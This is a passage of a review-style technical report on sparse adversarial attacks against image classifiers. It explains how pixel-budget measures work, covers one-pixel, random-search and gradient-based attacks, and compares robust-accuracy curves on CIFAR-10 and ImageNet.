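# How adversarial attacks on image classifiers depend on the number of pixels changed

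## What is counted, and what is measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". The classifiers in this report are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that the network mislabels it, though a person would usually still recognise what it shows. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and the procedure that finds it an attack.

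Croce and Hein point out in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that spam filters had a similar weakness earlier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the weakness in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a wrong label they had chosen, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, with black at 0 and white at 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly labelled.

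A dense perturbation changes all or nearly all of an image's pixels, each by very little. An attacker can instead change only a few pixels, each by as much as the image format allows, which is called a sparse perturbation. The pixel budget k is the largest number of pixels the attacker may change, and it ranges from one pixel to the whole image.

### An image as numbers

Each pixel of a colour image holds three colour values, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale them from whole numbers between 0 and 255 to a range from 0 to 1. Amplitude is how far the attacker moves a single colour value within that range.

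Most of the experiments use two collections of images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes that do not overlap, with 10,000 images set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. ImageNet is much larger and closer to ordinary photography. Its standard version has 1,000 categories, with photographs collected from Flickr and other search engines and each given one correct label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Experimenters commonly crop these photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 50 pixels are about the same share of an ImageNet crop.

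### Four sizes for one perturbation

Suppose an attacker changes two pixels. In one of them the red value rises by 0.6 and the green value falls by 0.3; in the other the blue value rises by 0.2. The literature has four common ways to say how large this perturbation is:

- L∞ is the largest single change, here 0.6.
- L1 is the sum of all changes, ignoring their signs: 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = √0.49 = 0.7.
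- L0 is a count of what changed at all. It is 3 for colour values and 2 for pixels.

One perturbation can be larger than another by some of the four measures and smaller by others. The table compares the example with two extreme cases on a CIFAR-10 image, using figures calculated by simple arithmetic.

| Perturbation | Pixels changed | Colour values changed | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
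| The two-pixel example | 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Every colour value moved by 8/255 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

The last two rows have almost the same L2 size, although one changes a single pixel and the other changes all of them. A limit on L2 therefore does not determine whether a perturbation is sparse or dense. A limit on L1 does not either, although L1 is often treated as the measure suited to sparse attacks. With an L1 limit of 3, an attacker can put the whole change in one pixel or spread it over an entire CIFAR-10 image at about 0.001 per colour value. Zhong and Liu (2024) warn in *Sparse-PGD* that an L1 limit does not guarantee sparsity, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) likewise distinguishes how much may change from how an attack allocates the change. None of the four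 measures accurately reflects what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for the three they use (L0, L2 and L∞).

L0 is also awkward to work with. It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change the pixel count. The set of permitted perturbations is also not convex. If the limit is one pixel, for example, the midpoint between two permitted changes at different pixels changes both pixels and exceeds the limit. Methods that move by small steps and then return to the permitted set work poorly under this constraint. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on an image's minimum pixel count, which is the smallest number of pixels whose change makes the classifier mislabel the image. An attack that succeeds with seven pixels shows that the minimum is at most seven, but fewer might be enough.

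### Pixels or colour values

Whether the two-pixel example counts as 2 or as 3 matters a good deal when comparing results. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, as do Zhong and Liu. Carlini and Wagner follow the same rule but relax it when they compare their attack with others that count differently. The attack in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) chooses each colour value independently, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can be changed instead of 1,024 pixels.

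Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, state that the two kinds of budget are not directly comparable, and they ran the same attack under both. The table gives their results as robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both before and under the attack. The two ImageNet networks were trained only on clean images. The two CIFAR-10 networks had adversarial training, in which developers attack the images during training so that the network learns to resist.

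| Network | Budget | Robust accuracy if the budget counts pixels | Robust accuracy if it counts colour values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 50 | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 24 | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 24 | 19.0% | 61.7% |

In the last row, changing only the unit shifts the figure by more than 40 points. A reader who overlooked the unit would think the same network either fragile or fairly robust.

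The two counts can be partly converted into each other, because changing k colour values alters at most k pixels, and changing k pixels alters at most 3k colour values. For an ideal attack, robust accuracy at k pixels therefore lies between robust accuracy at 3k colour values and at k colour values. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues needed to change a median of 11 colour values. If that were the true minimum for an image, its minimum pixel count could be anywhere from 4 to 11. The range is wide because an attack that minimises the number of colour values changed need not change all three in the same pixel.

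### Scores, confidence and the decision boundary

For each possible label, the network computes a raw score called the logit, and it predicts the label with the highest logit. The softmax then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For example, logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In this report, "confidence" means the softmax probability of the correct label, unless another label is named. The softmax formula does not ensure that a network with a confidence of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten.

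The logit margin is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the other labels. In the example, if the picture shows a cat, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. When the margin is negative, another label has a higher logit than the correct one, so the network mislabels the image. Attacks commonly try to lower the margin because it depends only on those two logits, whereas confidence also depends on the logits of the remaining labels.

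Every CIFAR-10 image can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. The decision boundary is the surface where two labels tie for the highest logit, and the relevant part for a correctly labelled image is where its margin reaches zero. Croce and Hein define the minimal adversarial perturbation as the step to the closest point with a different label. Which point is closest depends on the measure of distance, so an image can be near the boundary by one measure and far from it by another. Under L2, the attacker may move the image in any direction. With a small pixel budget, the attacker can change only a few coordinates, but can change those by a large amount. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, describe few-pixel attacks as a search through low-dimensional slices of the space.

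The gradient is a list of slopes, one per colour value, and each slope gives the rate at which the margin rises or falls when that value changes slightly. For small amplitudes, multiplying each slope by the change in its colour value and adding the results predicts the new margin well. But a sparse attacker may move a pixel from one end of the colour range to the other, and the slopes can change greatly along the way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that the error for a pixel with three colour values is at most 1.5 times λ, where λ is an upper limit on how quickly the slopes change as that pixel changes. In practice, the error can be large enough to make the predicted sizes useless. Partway through attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel had a correlation of −0.09.

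### What the attacker aims at and knows

In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, e.g. "ostrich", while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. An untargeted attack never requires more pixels than a targeted one, because the attacker can run a targeted attack towards every wrong label and keep the success that changes the fewest pixels. Su and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, with nine targeted attacks per image. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, and the difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on which one the attacker has to reach, so Carlini and Wagner report the easiest target, the hardest and a random one separately.

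Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole network and can compute its gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output, which may be the scores for all labels or, in the strictest version, only the top label. The attack of Croce and colleagues is black-box and needs the scores. It starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours, swaps some of them for others, and keeps the swap if the margin has fallen.

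More knowledge of the network has not reliably made sparse attacks stronger. At 50 pixels on the VGG-16 network, this random search failed on 1.8% of the images, while a white-box attack that follows the gradient failed on 13.0%. Later gradient-based attacks have caught up on some networks but not on others. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares two such attacks with the random search and finds that each of the three is strongest on at least one network.

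### Two kinds of curve

A confidence curve plots the network's confidence in the correct label against the number of changed pixels for one image, though such curves can also be averaged over many images. A budget curve plots robust accuracy on a whole test set against the pixel budget k. Each point is the share of images whose minimum pixel count is larger than k, and images that the network mislabels from the start are given a minimum count of zero. Cinà and colleagues plot the same information as the attacker's success rate, which rises as k grows, and call the result a robustness evaluation curve.

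Some attacks fix the budget k and look for any success within it, so each run gives one point on the budget curve and must be repeated for every budget of interest. Others try to minimise the number of pixels changed for each image, so a single run gives the whole curve. Either way, the curve depends on both the network and the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, at a budget of five pixels, the same standard CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 61.1% under one attack and 6.0% under another. A weak attack makes the curve too high, so the true curve lies at or below the lowest one found so far.

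An attack's success rate is often calculated only over images that the network labelled correctly before the attack, while robust accuracy is calculated over all images. If a network labels 80% of clean images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 90% of those, the success rate is 90% and robust accuracy is 8%, not 10%.

Neither kind of curve can substitute for the other. A budget curve records only how many pixels had been changed when each image's label changed. Suppose two images both change label at the fifth pixel. The classifier's confidence may fall evenly from 0.95 on one image, and on the other stay above 0.9 through four pixels and then drop at once, but both images contribute identically to the budget curve. A gradually falling budget curve is also not evidence that confidence falls gradually, because a thousand images whose confidence drops abruptly at different pixel counts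 will together produce a smooth slope.

Average confidence doesn't determine robust accuracy either. If average confidence at some budget is 0.5, every image may have confidence 0.5, with the rest of the probability scattered over nine other labels, and the network still labels all of them correctly. Or half the images may have confidence 1 and half 0, which makes robust accuracy 50%. Even for a single image, confidence doesn't always show whether the label is correct. Above 0.5 the correct label must rank first, but at 0.4 it may be ahead of several less likely labels or behind one more likely label, and only the logit margin distinguishes these cases.

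Published "confidence" figures may refer to a label other than the true one. Su and colleagues report confidence separately from success rate, and define it as the probability of the wrong label, averaged over successful attacks only. Many attacks also stop working on an image once the classifier mislabels it, as the strongest one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does. This is sensible for measuring robust accuracy, but it doesn't show how much further confidence in the true label would have fallen.

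## Can one pixel, or a handful, change the label?

Most early attacks spread a faint change over the whole image. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, asked whether changing one pixel could make a network mislabel an image, and how strong the change would have to be. They called a pixel critical if changing it alone had this effect, and they looked for critical pixels only in images that the network had labelled correctly.

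The networks took images rescaled so that colour values ran from a negative lower limit to a positive upper limit. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used a crude test that picked a pixel at random, kept the sign of each of its three colour values and replaced the size with a fixed number p. With p = 5, for example, the values 0.4, −0.9 and 1.1 become 5, −5 and 5. They tried p = 1, 5, 10 and 100 on 1,000 test images per dataset, making half as many random draws for each image as it has pixels.

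On CIFAR-10 with p = 100, almost 80% of the sampled pixels were critical. The share was lower for handwritten digits, where most pixels are background, and for a dataset of larger images (96 by 96 pixels). For ImageNet, the researchers changed random sets of 50 pixels at a time.

The 80% figure does not carry over to real images. The test did not keep the new values within the valid colour range, and a value of 100 presumably lies far outside it, so no ordinary image file could hold such a pixel. The authors acknowledged this. Smaller values of p produced fewer critical pixels, but even at p = 1, changing one pixel caused an automobile to be labelled "truck" and a cat to be labelled "dog".

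### Local search

Their second attack keeps every colour value valid and chooses its pixels more carefully. It first tests a random tenth of the pixels by changing each one on its own and recording the network's confidence in the correct label. It then takes the five pixels that lower confidence most and multiplies their colour values by 1.5. A value that would pass one end of the valid range wraps around to the other end. If the label has not changed, the next round tests the pixels in small squares around those five. The search continues this way for up to 150 rounds.

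On CIFAR-10 the successful attacks changed 3.0% to 3.8% of the pixels on average, which is 31 to 38 pixels. On ImageNet they changed 0.40% to 0.55%, or roughly 200 to 280 pixels. Fewer might have been enough, because the attack adds five pixels per round and never restores one that turns out to be unnecessary. Pushing the correct label out of the network's top four guesses on CIFAR-10 took more pixels, about 74 on average, and after the attack the correct label was outside the top four for 60% of test images. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the published version of this work by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, drops the critical-pixel test and adds targeted attacks. These got 71% of eligible images labeled "airplane" but only 21% labeled "frog".

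### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had used single-pixel changes to alter labels, apart from that of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, who had treated them as a starting point for attacks on more pixels. They limited the attacker to one pixel and let it see only the probabilities that the network gives to the labels. To find the pixel they used differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of guesses by combining them and needs no gradient. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

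1. A candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its new red, green and blue values.
2. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. Their positions are spread evenly over the image, and their colours follow a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the scale from 0 to 255.
3. In every round, each candidate gets one rival. The attack picks three candidates a, b and c at random and computes a + 0.5 × (b − c) for each of the five numbers. If their horizontal positions are 10, 20 and 14, the rival's is 13.
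4. The rival takes the candidate's place if it gives the target label a higher probability. Otherwise the old candidate stays.
5. The search stops when the target label's probability passes 50%, or after 100 rounds.

The paper's formula has a plus sign between b and c, which is almost certainly a misprint for a minus sign. The method is named after the difference between candidates, and with a plus sign the new candidates' values would average double those of the existing ones and soon fall outside the image. For ImageNet, Su and colleagues searched for the pixel that most reduces confidence in the correct label and stopped once that confidence fell below 5%.

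The search is slow, taking 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations of the network per adversarial image on CIFAR-10 and 25,600 on ImageNet. The changes were also large, with an average amplitude of about 0.5 to 0.6 for each colour value of the chosen pixel. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* describes a later attack that often needs about a tenth as many evaluations. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examines 32 studies and finds that differential evolution is still the dominant method.

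### Two very different success rates

Su and colleagues attacked three common network designs on both the original CIFAR-10 test images and a version from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test images | Goal | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle copy | Any wrong label | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
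| Kaggle copy | One given wrong label | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Original | Any wrong label | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original | One given wrong label | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |

The test images are one reason for the gap. The Kaggle copy has 300,000 of them, of which 290,000 are junk images that do not count towards the competition score, according to *CIFAR 10*, a description accompanying a mirror of the dataset. Su and colleagues saw rotated, clipped and blurred images among them, and some with a few random bad pixels. Networks tend to be less confident about such images, so a smaller perturbation can change the label.

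Su and colleagues also selected images differently for the two datasets. On the Kaggle copy, they attacked every image they drew and treated the network's prediction as the correct label, even where it was wrong. On the original set, they attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly. Misclassified images probably lie near a decision boundary more often than correctly classified ones, so this difference would also raise the Kaggle figures. Su and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

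The Kaggle success rates for "any wrong label" also combine nine targeted attacks per image, whereas the original-set rates come from a single untargeted attack. This difference hardly matters, because combining targeted attacks on the original set gives 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%.

The lower figures are the better guide to ordinary images. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, later ran the same search on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, excluding those the network already mislabelled. The attack succeeded on 33% with a ResNet and 59% with LeNet, a much older and smaller network. Much higher figures still circulate. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes a success rate of 70.97%, with 97.47% confidence in the wrong label, from an early version of the one-pixel paper. Morshed and colleagues write that one pixel can "reliably" cause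 high-confidence errors. On the original test set, however, the attack failed on about two thirds of the images or more, and where it succeeded, average confidence in the wrong label was only 54% to 60%.

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against AlexNet, an early deep network, on 16.04% of 150 images, or about 24. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 23%. The search had about 50 times as many positions to choose from as on CIFAR-10 but was allowed no more evaluations, so a longer search might have succeeded on more images. Average confidence in the wrong label was 22.91%, which can be enough to rank first among 1,000 labels.

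### Three and five pixels

Each candidate attack is a list of five numbers per pixel, so a three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers and a five-pixel candidate has 25. On the easier Kaggle images, Su and colleagues succeeded 86.53% of the time with three pixels and 86.34% with five.

The three-pixel and five-pixel success rates may not be comparable, because the paper is inconsistent about which networks they come from. The table's caption assigns the three-pixel result to the all-convolutional network and the five-pixel result to Network in Network, but the text assigns both to the all-convolutional network. If the caption is right, success rose from 68.71% with one pixel to 86.53% with three on the all-convolutional network, and from 72.85% with one pixel to 86.34% with five on Network in Network. If the text is right, going from three pixels to five made the attack slightly worse, by about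 one image in 500. This can happen when a search runs out of time, though not with an ideal attack, since a five-pixel budget permits every three-pixel change. On either reading, changing a few pixels worked clearly better than changing one. The chance of reaching a given wrong label roughly doubled, to 40.57% with three pixels and 44.00% with five.

### One, thirty and all 1,024 pixels

Su and colleagues also compared their results on the original test set with earlier results for attacks that changed about 30 pixels or the whole image. The earlier results all come from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, who had compared their local search with the fast gradient sign method. That method changes every colour value by the same small amount in a single step, up or down depending on the sign of its slope.

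| Network | Pixels changed | Attack | Reported success | Success on correctly labelled images only | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | 1 | One-pixel | 35.20% | 35.2% | 60.08% |
| Network in Network | 33 | Local search | 97.89% | 97.5% | 72% |
| Network in Network | 1,024 | Fast gradient sign | 93.67% | 92.4% | 93% |
| VGG | 1 | One-pixel | 31.40% | 31.4% | 53.58% |
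| VGG | 30 | Local search | 97.98% | 97.5% | 77% |
| VGG | 1,024 | Fast gradient sign | 90.93% | 88.7% | 90% |

The fifth column corrects the success rates that Su and colleagues list for the two older attacks. Their figures are the network's error rates on the whole test set under attack, so they include the 16.54% or 19.79% of images that the network mislabelled before any attack. Excluding those images lowers the figures by up to about two points.

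The larger problem is that the rows differ in more than pixel count. An attacker allowed to change all 1,024 pixels could copy the 30-pixel attack, so the lower success in the 1,024-pixel rows must come from something other than the pixel limit. One possible cause is how much each colour value changes. The one-pixel attack can use any colour. The local search changed each colour value it touched by about 1.2 on average in the rescaled units (calculated from the reported averages for Network in Network), while the fast gradient sign method changed every value by 0.2. The networks also differ, because each team trained its own.

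The choice of attack matters even more. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also trained versions of both networks with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values passing between layers. The local search did as well against these versions as before, but the fast gradient sign method produced an error rate of only 70.69% on Network in Network and changed no labels on VGG. If Su and colleagues had copied these results instead, altering the whole image would have appeared to have no effect on VGG.

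The confidence column has the same weakness, and the attacks also stop at different points, so the rise in confidence from below about 60% to 90% or more cannot be attributed to the number of pixels. Su and colleagues concluded from the comparison that changing one pixel is enough for most natural images, but in their own results it worked on about a third. The increase from about a third of images at one pixel to nearly all at about 30 is probably too large to be an artefact of the set-up, but the table doesn't reliably show how the success rate changes between those points or beyond them.

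### Where the vulnerable pixels lie

Vargas and Su tested how much the exact position of the pixel matters. For each successful one-pixel attack on the ResNet, they applied the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels instead. The attack still worked in 31.3% of cases, compared with 3.1% when they moved the change to a random position in the image. The figures for LeNet were similar, at 33.1% and 4.9%, although LeNet was much easier to attack. Each unit in a layer of these networks takes input from a small patch of the image, called its receptive field, and neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields. Vargas and Su therefore attribute the vulnerability to the patch rather than the individual pixel.

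Successful attacks also clustered near the centre of the image, while failed ones were farther out and more evenly spread. That would make sense if the object is usually in the middle. Vargas and Su then traced the effect of the changed pixel from layer to layer and found that it often spreads widely even when the label stays the same. The disturbance inside the network was strong in two failed attacks, but confidence fell from 99% to 52% in one and only from 100% to 99% in the other.

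Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ranked the pixels of ImageNet images by how much a slight change to each affects confidence in the correct label. The top tenth contained more than 23% of the pixels their local-search attack had chosen, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This ranking therefore helps to locate useful pixels, but most of the chosen pixels were outside the top tenth.

The changed pixels tend to have extreme colours. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) attacked a network that looks for dividing cells in microscope images. Among the attacks that made the network miss these cells, 2,214 used pure yellow, with red and green at their maximum and blue at zero. Another 122 used pure white, and the rest used yellows with slightly more blue.

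All these searches can miss a vulnerable pixel. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, avoided the problem by using images so simple that they could try every pixel. Each image showed a line in pure black and white, and the label depended only on whether the line's angle was between 0° and 40°. They trained 75 small networks on every possible image until each network labelled all of them correctly, then flipped each pixel of each image in turn. Every network mislabelled some images after a single flip, but only when the line's angle was close to 0° or 40°, the true boundaries between the classes. Most of the harmful flips were away from the edges of the line, where a person would find no information about its angle. Harmful flips became rarer as the images grew from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels.

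## How does accuracy fall as the pixel budget grows?

Testing every possible change, as Kügler and colleagues did, still works for one pixel on CIFAR-10 if the attacker keeps to extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 1. There are eight such colours and 1,024 positions, which makes 8,192 changes to test. Two pixels give about 34 million changes, and three give about 91 billion. For ten pixels, the number of possible sets of positions alone is

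1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1,015 ÷ 10! ≈ 3.3 × 10²³.

Dividing by 10! (10 × 9 × … × 1) counts each set of ten pixels only once, regardless of order. A computer testing a billion images per second would need more than ten million years to test every set, even with only one colour per pixel.

Cinà and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of pixels that must change to fool a classifier is an NP-hard problem. Every known method that solves all cases of such a problem can require an amount of computation that grows extremely fast with the problem's size.

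Attackers need only a set of pixels that works, though, which is far easier to find than the best set. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an example with a budget of 20 pixels, in which 50 of the 1,024 pixels help the attacker and the label changes once the set contains ten of them. Drawing a new random set each time would take at least 70 million tries on average, while swapping one random pixel at a time, and keeping the swap only if the margin falls, takes about 300. Swapping relies on the pixels' effects roughly adding up, so that the search can collect helpful pixels one by one. On the paper's networks, the effect of a swap was almost exactly the effect of the pixel added plus that of the pixel removed (correlations of 0.95 to 1.00).

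### How the main attacks search

Croce and colleagues' random search, Sparse-RS, works by such swaps. Every candidate has k changed pixels, so the search always stays within the pixel limit. The number of pixels swapped at once shrinks during the search. In the settings that Zhong and Liu use, it starts at 80% of the budget, or 16 pixels when k is 20, and ends at one or two. Large swaps bring quick progress early on, but later they would mostly discard pixels that already help. The search can be very fast. With 150 pixels on the VGG-16 ImageNet network, it succeeded on every correctly labelled image, using 171 evaluations of the network on average and no more than 25 for half of the images.

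Sparse-PGD, the attack of Zhong and Liu, uses the gradient instead. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the standard method of moving in small steps and returning to the permitted set after each one. The attack keeps a colour change ready for every pixel, and a mask of zeros and ones selects the k pixels where the change takes effect. A mask of zeros and ones has no slopes to follow, so the attack also gives each pixel a score that can vary continuously. Each step then goes as follows:

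1. The mask becomes 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and 0 for all others.
2. The attack computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as confidence in the correct label falls.
3. It moves the colour values by 0.25 in whichever direction raises the loss, and cuts them off at the ends of the valid range.
4. It adjusts the scores in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If the same k pixels have stayed in the mask for three steps without success, it replaces all the scores with random ones.

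There are two versions. The "projected" one updates colours only at the k selected pixels, and the "unprojected" one updates them everywhere.

Zhong and Liu measured how much each part of their attack contributes, using a network adversarially trained against L1 attacks and a budget of 20 pixels. They started from PGD₀, an older attack by Croce and Hein that takes an ordinary gradient step and then keeps only the k pixels that changed most. PGD₀ left a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Separating the mask from the colours weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding the random restarts lowered it to 18.1%, so even this gradient-based attack gets much of its strength from chance.

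σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest number of changed colour values. A true count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes, so the attack replaces it with a smooth stand-in. A value that changes by x adds x² ÷ (x² + 0.001) to the total. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, one of 0.1 as 0.91 and one of 0.01 as 0.09. For the two-pixel example at the start of this report, where three colour values change by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 2.96 instead of 3.

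Tiny changes add so little to this total that minimising it alone tends to spread faint changes over the whole image. σ-zero therefore cancels all changes smaller than a threshold after every step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the classifier mislabels the image and falls while the label is correct, so the attack alternates between removing changes and restoring the wrong label.

A similar stand-in can count pixels. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) add up the squares of a pixel's three colour changes to get s, then count the pixel as 1 − exp(−s ÷ 2σ²), where σ is a small constant. With σ at 0.05, the same example gives a count of 2.00. Their attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image they tried, but they set no limit on the number of pixels, so this success rate doesn't show how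 accuracy changes with the pixel budget.

How σ-zero compares with other attacks depends on the test. Cinà and colleagues found that, with budgets of 24 to 150 colour values and at most 1,000 steps, σ-zero made the network mislabel more images than Sparse-RS or Sparse-PGD did in most comparisons. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead allowed 20 changed pixels and ran every attack for 10,000 steps. On nine CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, σ-zero then left a robust accuracy of 19% to 37%, while Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD together left 5% to 14%. One likely reason is that σ-zero gains nothing from changing all three colour values of a pixel, even though a pixel budget counts them as one change.

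Because the attacks fail in different cases, Zhong and Liu combined them into an ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack. It runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each, moving an image to the next attack only if the previous one failed. If computing a gradient takes as much computation as two evaluations of the network, an image on which all three attacks fail requires the equivalent of 70,000 evaluations.

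*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced Gradient-guided Random Search, a single attack meant to replace the ensemble. Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the margin falls, but it chooses the pixels at random with probabilities weighted by the gradient. A pixel whose predicted gain is four standard deviations above average is about 2.7 times as likely to enter the set of changed pixels as an average one. The weighting is stronger for pixels leaving the set, since the gradient is often a better guide to which of the changed pixels matter least. The gradient also determines whether each colour value of a new pixel is set to its minimum or maximum. Until a swap succeeds, the search doesn't propose the same pixel again unless there are no untried pixels left.

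The random choice guards against errors in the gradient's predictions, which are often wrong for a full pixel change. The margin check matters more. When the search accepted every swap without this check, robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 4.6% to 26.1%. With the check, the search came within one percentage point of the ensemble or beat it in 17 of 18 main tests, using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

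### The curve for a standard network

The table shows a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against the ensemble, as reported in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The accuracy at k = 0 comes from a closely related network that Zhong and Liu trained. The last two columns are averages since the row above, calculated from the other columns.

| Pixel budget k | Robust accuracy | Points lost per extra pixel | Surviving images lost per extra pixel |
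|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | – | – |
| 3 | 20.6% | 24.4 | 40% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 7.5 | 47% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 59% |

Accuracy falls most steeply at the start, with no initial range of harmless changes, and then levels off. Changing three pixels, or 0.3% of the image, removes more than three quarters of the accuracy, and changing ten removes almost all of it.

The curve flattens because fewer correctly classified images remain, not because later pixels have less effect. Each extra pixel causes about half of the remaining images to be misclassified, so the curve is close to exponential decay. This proportion seems to rise slightly, although the last row is based on two correctly classified images out of 2,000.

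The table has no values for one and two pixels, where the curve is steepest. Vargas and Su's one-pixel attack made a ResNet misclassify 33% of the images it had labelled correctly, which suggests that the first pixel does somewhat less damage than the average of 40%. But their search was weaker than the ensemble, so the true figure for one pixel may be higher.

On ImageNet, the ensemble reduced a standard ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 17.6% at 20 pixels, 2.6% at 50 and 0.3% at 100. Each added pixel again lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points as the budget grows, but here robust accuracy halves about every 11 pixels between 20 and 50, and about every 16 between 50 and 100. A budget of 100 pixels is only 0.2% of each image.

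### How training moves the curve

The most common form of adversarial training uses dense perturbations, often with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The next table compares two networks trained on dense perturbations with one trained on sparse ones. Gowal and colleagues trained the first against L∞ attacks, and Sehwag and colleagues trained the second against L2 attacks. The third comes from sparse adversarial training (sAT).

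| Pixel budget k | Trained against L∞ attacks | Trained against L2 attacks | Trained against sparse attacks (sAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | 89.8% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 44.3% | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 31.3% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 6.3% | 4.7% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

The figures for k = 0 again come from Zhong and Liu, and the rest are the ensemble's results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. For the first two networks, Zhong and Liu's runs on the whole CIFAR-10 test set at 10, 15 and 20 pixels agree with the ensemble's results to within about one point.

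Training against dense attacks gives limited protection from sparse ones. At five pixels, the L∞-trained network labels 44.3% of the images correctly, compared with 5.7% for the standard network. But its accuracy follows a curve similar to the standard network's, stretched over more pixels, and is close to zero at 30 pixels. The L2-trained network's accuracy falls almost linearly up to ten pixels, by about six percentage points per pixel, and then more slowly.

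The sAT network's accuracy falls nearly linearly up to 20 pixels, by 2.3 to 2.7 points per pixel, so each extra pixel causes the network to misclassify about the same number of additional images. On the standard network, changing the first few pixels is enough to cause most images to be misclassified.

Seven other CIFAR-10 networks trained on dense perturbations had between 5.2% and 13.7% accuracy when the attack could change 20 pixels. The two networks trained against L1 attacks did a little better in Zhong and Liu's tests, at about 17%. L1 attacks often concentrate their changes in relatively few pixels, so the training partly resembles the test. This improvement came with lower accuracy on clean images, at 76.2% and 80.7%.

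On ImageNet, L∞ training helps mainly at larger budgets. The table gives the ensemble's results for five networks. Unlike the ResNets, the XCiT is a transformer.

| ImageNet network | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
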